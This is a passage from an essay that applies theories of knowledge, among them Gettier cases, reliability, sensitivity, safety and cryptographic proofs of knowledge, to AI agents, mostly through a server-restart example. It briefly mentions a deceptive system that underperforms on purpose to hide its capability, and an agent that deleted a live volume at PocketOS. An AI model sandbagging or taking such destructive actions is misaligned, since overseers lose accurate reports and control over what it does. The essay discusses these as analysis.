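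The condition can also exclude beliefs that seem to be knowledge. Suppose the leak is real and fills 7.8 gigabytes, but the file lists 7.9. The agent has reasoned from a false figure, though the error doesn't affect whether the restart will work.

### Premises that another model wrote

Checking an agent's premises is harder if its software doesn't record where they came from. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe an agent that calls a tool named "risk expert". The tool passes the question to a second language model and returns that model's opinion. The agent's software stores this opinion as a tool result, just as it would store the result of a database query, and the agent treats it as an observation.

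They compare this to a Gettier case, because a claim gains credibility without any connection to what would make it true. They ask whether the agent system has grounds for its own conclusions, not whether a user should trust them. They propose labelling every tool as an observer of the world, a computation on existing observations, or a generator of text, and never counting generated text as an observation.

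The paper also states a theorem that circular justification is inevitable in such systems. The theorem assumes that the software treats all tool results as observations, whatever produced them, and lets generated statements influence which claims the system accepts. The conclusion nearly restates those assumptions. "Circular" is also too strong for some of the systems the theorem covers, because a second model that has read different logs can supply information that the first one lacked.

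The labels are still useful. If a language model had written the status file by summarising old logs, the agent would know from the label "generator" not to treat the leak as something anyone had measured. But an ordinary status file counts as an observation, and the agent couldn't tell from the label that it was out of date. Romanchuk and Bondar's sample code also requires confirmation before it treats an observation as strong, which here would mean checking the server's memory.

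### A reliable process

Some philosophers require reliability instead of justification, holding that a true belief is knowledge if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. An observer can measure the reliability of an agent's process from a log. If the agent has relied on status files 1,000 times and been right 970 times, the process is 97 percent reliable.

The restart with the outdated file passes this test because the agent used a process that is nearly always right. A process can also be reliable only because the outcome it predicts is common. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, gives the example of a disease that affects 2 percent of patients. An algorithm that almost never reports the disease will be right about 98 percent of the time, even if its output has little to do with who is ill. Similarly, if one restart in a thousand corrupts the disk,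 an agent that always expects no corruption is right 99.9 percent of the time without examining anything.

High reliability may not be enough for knowledge. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, considers someone who concludes from the long odds that their lottery ticket has lost. This reasoning is almost always right, but the person doesn't know that the ticket has lost, because only a few balls would have had to fall differently for it to win. They can know by reading the result in a respected newspaper, even though newspapers occasionally make mistakes.

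A related theory counts a belief as knowledge only if the fact caused the belief. In its simplest form, this theory can't count forecasts as knowledge, because the fact comes after the belief. A restart, for example, succeeds after the agent has formed its expectation.

### Sensitivity

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge has to track the truth. A belief is *sensitive* if the subject would not hold it if it were false.

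To test this, an observer makes the smallest change to the server that would cause the restart to fail, then checks whether the agent still expects it to succeed. With the outdated file, the observer could make the lock survive restarts. The file would still list a leak and the agent would still expect success, so its belief is insensitive, which seems to be the right result.

Sensitivity gives a stranger result for an agent connected to a live database. The agent would notice if somebody deleted the database, so its belief that the database exists is sensitive. But its belief that it isn't in a perfect replica built for testing is insensitive, because it would still believe this if it were in one. The agent would therefore know that it is looking at a live database without knowing that it isn't looking at a replica. Philosophers usually make this point about a person who knows that he has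 hands but doesn't know that he isn't the handless victim of a deceiving demon. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity for this reason.

Whether a belief meets the condition also depends, oddly, on its wording. Suppose that all the façades in Henry's county are green and all the real barns are red, though Henry doesn't know this. Because nobody would have put a red façade there, his belief that he sees a *red barn* may be sensitive even if his belief that he sees a *barn* is not.

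### Safety

A belief is sensitive if the subject would not hold it if it were false. In 1999 the philosopher Ernest Sosa proposed reversing this condition. A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in every nearby situation in which the subject holds it.

A person's belief that no demon is deceiving them is safe, meaning it could not easily have been false, if there are no such demons nearby. An agent's belief that it isn't in a replica of the real environment is less safe, because developers often build replicas to test agents. If a developer runs the same agent in both the replica and the real environment every day, the belief could easily have been false.

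An observer can measure safety by re-running the agent in slightly changed situations. Here is how this might work for the outdated file.

1. Save the agent and the server as they were just before the restart, and make 100 copies.
2. Change each copy a little. Some might have a different fault, a heavier load or a more recent status file.
3. Record whether the agent expects a restart to work. Suppose it does in 90 copies.
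4. Restart those 90 and count the failures. Suppose there are 27.

The error rate is 27/90, or 30 percent. This excludes the ten copies in which the agent didn't expect success, because a belief's safety depends only on situations where the agent holds it. With 90 runs, the true rate could be roughly 20 to 40 percent, and the belief would be unsafe at any rate in that range. The original restart worked, as the agent expected, but the agent could easily have been wrong.

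On the strict definition, a single failure in a nearby situation would have been enough to rule out knowledge. In practice, an observer needs to set a limit on the acceptable error rate, since even 90 successes in a row would be compatible with a rate of about 3 percent. The reasonable limit may depend on the action. Some philosophers argue that the practical stakes affect whether a person knows something, so that someone with an urgent bill to pay needs better evidence to know that the bank opens on Saturday. This view is controversial, but a supervisor doesn't have to take a side to set a stricter limit for deleting a volume than for restarting a server.

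The safety test also gives the wrong result in some cases. Suppose restarts always clear this server's faults, and the agent expects a restart to succeed because it misread a date in the log as an instruction to restart. The belief passes the test because it is true in every nearby situation, even though the misread date gives the agent no good reason to expect success. The observer could catch this by also testing other beliefs that the agent forms from misread dates.

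An example by the philosopher Juan Comesaña shows the opposite problem. Judy gives guests accurate directions to a Halloween party, but she has orders to move the party if a man named Michael turns up. One guest nearly came dressed as Michael, and if he had, Judy's directions would have misled him. He didn't, so his directions were accurate, and Comesaña thinks he knows where the party is. Similarly, an agent might look up the location of backups in a directory that gives correct addresses to everyone except users with a particular test credential. If an operator almost started the agent with that credential but didn't, the agent seems to know where the backups are, even though its belief could easily have been false.

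### Who decides which situations are close?

The 30 percent error rate in the worked example depends on how the observer varied the copies. Suppose that 30 of the 90 copies in which the agent expected success had a full disk, and that the restart failed in 27 of these and succeeded in the other 63 copies. With the same agent, file and original restart, the error rate would have been 4.5 percent if only 5 percent of the copies had had a full disk, and 54 percent if 60 percent had.

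Vandenburgh explains why a simple measure of distance between data can't settle which situations are close. If a patient shifts by a few centimetres during an x-ray, nearly every pixel changes even though the situation is almost the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's x-ray with a sick patient's, the image is identical to the sick patient's even though the situation is very different. Server logs have the same problem. New timestamps alter every line without changing anything important, while one outdated line can make a prediction worthless.

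Vandenburgh suggests that which possibilities count as close depends on what is likely where people use the system. An algorithm that mistakes SARS for Covid-19 may give safe diagnoses in a hospital that never sees SARS. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of Covid-19 are unsafe, because each patient could easily have had SARS instead. By this standard, an observer should vary the server's faults about as often as they vary in that company's records. The agent might then know that a restart will work at one company but lack that knowledge at another, even though it does exactly the same thing at both.

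That makes the choice less arbitrary but doesn't remove it, because records don't cover faults that have never happened, and someone has to choose how far back to look. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who thinks knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts, holds that we may have to decide whether someone knows something before we can tell whether their belief was safe. If he is right, safety can't serve as an independent test of knowledge. An observer can still use varied re-runs to measure how fragile a belief is, provided they report which variations they chose. Choosing the variations before seeing any results would also stop a developer from dropping the ones the agent fails.

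### What counts as the same process?

Both reliability and safety require the observer to describe how the agent formed its belief, and the same restart can be described in many ways. The invented figures below show how much the choice of description can matter.

| Description of the process | Correct expectations | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a status file on any server | 970 of 1,000 | 97% |
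| Reading the status file on this server | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Reading this file after its updating program has crashed | 63 of 90 | 70% |

All three descriptions are true, and philosophers call the problem of choosing which one to use when judging reliability the *generality problem*. Broad descriptions leave out the circumstances that made the belief lucky. A description narrow enough to include every detail fits only one event, so the process is either 100 percent or 0 percent reliable.

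Part of the problem is easier with machines, because an observer can change one input at a time and see which ones affect the forecast, which is impossible to do cleanly with a person. If the agent's forecast never changes with the file's date, there is good reason to describe the process as "reading the file regardless of its age". But language-model agents also raise the new question of what to hold fixed between runs, because an agent's belief may depend on its network, its instructions, the software around it and the random choice of words.

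### Why adding conditions doesn't end the problem

In 1994 the philosopher Linda Zagzebski gave a recipe for building counterexamples to almost any definition of knowledge that adds a condition to justified true belief. It starts with a belief that is justified and meets the new condition but is false, then changes the case so that the belief is true by luck. In her example, Mary sees her husband's brother in the living room and mistakes him for her husband, though her eyesight is good and the light is normal. If her husband is also in the room, out of sight, her belief that he is there is true, but she doesn't know it.

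The recipe also works for engineering rules. A company might require an agent to consult only status files that an independent program has checked within the past hour. Eventually a file will become inaccurate within an hour of its check and a restart will work anyway, so the agent's expectation will be correct only by luck. The same can happen under any rule that leaves some room for error.

Sosa's later theory avoids the recipe by defining knowledge as belief that is true *because* of the believer's competence. A belief can be both competent and true without meeting this definition, just as an archer's shot can be both skilful and successful without succeeding because of the skill. This happens if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back to the target.

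An observer can look for this link after the event. If the server was leaking memory, the restart would have freed several gigabytes. If memory use was normal beforehand and the restart removed a database lock, the fault cleared for a different reason than the agent expected. This check needs only one run, and the observer doesn't have to decide which situations are close. But the agent that queried the only real server among 99 dummies also passes, because its reading of that server did produce the right answer. Sosa accepts this consequence in Henry's case and says that Henry knows he is seeing a barn.

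### The machine's knowledge and the user's

An agent might know that a restart will work when its supervisor doesn't, for example if the agent has examined the lock and the supervisor has no reason to trust the agent. Or the supervisor might know because they tested the restart on a copy, while the agent expects it to work only because of an outdated file.

Vandenburgh argues that an algorithm deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. His main example is a hospital's algorithm for detecting Covid-19 that relies partly on the space above a patient's shoulders, which happened to differ between the two collections of images used to train it. The algorithm could be accurate in practice, but a doctor who relied on it would be depending on how patients happened to stand.

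Pritchard also writes about the user. He thinks generative AI can't know anything itself because it has no beliefs. He compares it to a parachute that opens 99 percent of the time but comes close to failing on every jump. Generative AI is usually accurate, he argues, but it imitates expert answers regardless of whether they are true, so it could easily give a false one. A person who simply trusts it therefore doesn't gain knowledge, although someone who also checks its answers can.

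The argument is more convincing for some outputs than for others. Pritchard judges generative AI as a single source, but safety depends on the particular belief and how it was formed. A model might name the capital of France correctly however a user words the question, but invent a different reference each time for an obscure court case. Varied re-runs could distinguish these cases. Pritchard also takes the fact that models usually withdraw a false claim when a user objects as a sign that they were never concerned with the truth. But a model that gives way to every objection would also withdraw true claims, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about how the model produced the original answer.

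Whether the agent or the supervisor needs to know depends on who decides. If a supervisor approves every restart, the agent's reasons matter less than the supervisor's own evidence. When the agent acts alone, nobody else can notice that the file is out of date.

### Defining knowledge physically

Some definitions leave out justification. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that replacing it with reliability made it easier to explain how animals can know things, since a dog can't give reasons. Machines raise the same issue. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) goes further by seeking a definition that would apply to any physical object, without assuming that it has beliefs. He wants to tell whether a robot vacuum cleaner has developed a sophisticated understanding of human psychology by examining its internals rather than relying on its answers or bets.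 A deceptive system might accept losses now to appear less capable than it is.

He considers four definitions and finds a counterexample to each.

| An object gains knowledge when | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| it comes to resemble its surroundings | A computer can store a map as ones and zeros that look nothing like the coast |
| its state carries more information about its surroundings | Light striking a rock leaves traces of everything nearby |
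| its usable digital states carry more such information | A video camera records more than a person learns, but builds no model of what it sees |
| its actions become more closely fitted to its surroundings | A ship's crew maps a coast, then the ship sinks before anyone uses the map |

*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* gives a test for the fourth definition. The test is to move the agent into a different environment without warning and compare its performance with how well it would have done there from the start. The more its performance drops because of the move, the more it had learned about its old environment. In one example, a go-kart detects a right turn ahead and prepares for it, so it does badly if someone replaces the turn with a left one at the last moment. A simpler go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does no worse after the switch, because it hadn't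 prepared for a turn. Adding a camera that records every lap doesn't change the simpler go-kart's result, since it never uses the recordings.

An observer could let an agent watch several hundred restarts succeed on the server, then move it to one where only restores work. An agent that had learned from the restarts would waste time trying more of them. But the test measures how committed an agent is to one view of the world, whether or not that view is true. An agent that had wrongly concluded that the restarts were failing would also carry its error to the new server. The observer therefore has to check that the agent performed well before the move, and even this would not rule out the agent with the outdated file.

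Flint's sunken ship also shows why an observer might not want to define knowledge by its use. If a robot vacuum cleaner contains a model of human psychology that it isn't using, that model could become important later, and the observer would want to find it before the robot acts on it.

### What an extractor can obtain

Cryptographers have a definition of knowledge that works for machines and doesn't require the machine to act on what it knows. They need one because a computer often has to prove that it holds a secret key without revealing the key. In a *proof of knowledge*, a machine counts as knowing a secret if an efficient program, called an extractor, could recover the secret by running the machine, rewinding it and running it again. The extractor has to succeed whenever the machine has more than a negligible chance of convincing a checker.

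A simplified example shows how rewinding helps. A machine has a secret number *x*. It picks a random number *r* and commits to it. The checker then chooses a number *c*, and the machine must reply with

r + c × x

A single reply doesn't reveal *x*, because the checker doesn't know *r*. But an extractor can ask with c = 3 and receive 25, return the machine to the moment after it chose *r*, and ask again with c = 5. If the second reply is 39, subtracting the first reply from the second gives 2x = 14, so x = 7. Any machine that can answer both questions correctly must therefore have *x* in some form. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic that also lets the checker confirm a reply without learning *x*.

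Offering an agent many bets from the same starting point to recover its expectations follows a similar idea. The cryptographic definition also handles the sunken ship well, since anyone who had reached the map in time could have read the coastline from it. It is less helpful with the video camera. If a program could work out the coastline from the recordings in a reasonable time, the camera would count as knowing the coastline, even though the program did most of the computation.

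The definition works for passwords because an extractor can't find them without the machine. But an extractor with access to a server could measure how often restarts work by trying them, so recovering that figure wouldn't show that the agent had it. An observer would have to deny the extractor every source of information except the agent.

Under the definition, it also doesn't matter how a machine got a secret. A machine that guessed a password correctly can open the account as well as one that received it from the owner, and the password will work until someone changes it. An extractor would likewise recover the true expectation "the restart will work" from the agent with the outdated file, but that expectation may be wrong at the next fault.

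### Is reliable accuracy enough?

A practical supervisor could reply that it doesn't matter whether the agent's accurate expectations count as knowledge. If the agent is right 97 percent of the time, its restarts are equally useful either way. Ordinary usage gives this reply some support. When a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer is the number who say "Vienna", whatever their reasons. The philosopher Edward Craig also argued that people need the concept of knowledge mainly to identify reliable informants.

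The reply is right for frequent actions that use few resources and take place in stable conditions. An observer with a log of a thousand restarts can predict the outcomes of the next hundred without knowing what the agent bases its expectations on, if the faults and files stay much the same.

The log is much less useful for an action the agent has never taken. No one can estimate from experience how often an agent is right about deleting a live database, so the supervisor has to look at its reasons. At PocketOS, a long record of successful restarts would have been no reassurance about the deletion. Correct guesses about other volumes would have helped only if they rested on something that also applied to the deleted one.

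An overall success rate also doesn't show whether errors will happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 servers each have an agent that is wrong about restarts 3 percent of the time. If the errors are independent and every server fails on the same day, about 30 agents will be wrong, and almost never more than 50. But the agents could have the same error rate because they all rely on one program to update their status files, and it breaks down on 3 percent of days. On those days, all 1,000 could be wrong.

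A defender of reliability can accept all this and say that the supervisor measured reliability over the wrong situations. The varied re-runs also produce a success rate, which is 70 percent in the worked example. If the next fault is likely to resemble those in the re-runs, this rate is a better guide to it than the 97 percent in the log. On this view, safety is just reliability in nearby situations. The supervisor then doesn't need the word "knowledge", but still has to find out that the agent was relying on the status file, because otherwise the supervisor would have no reason to include an outdated one among the variations.
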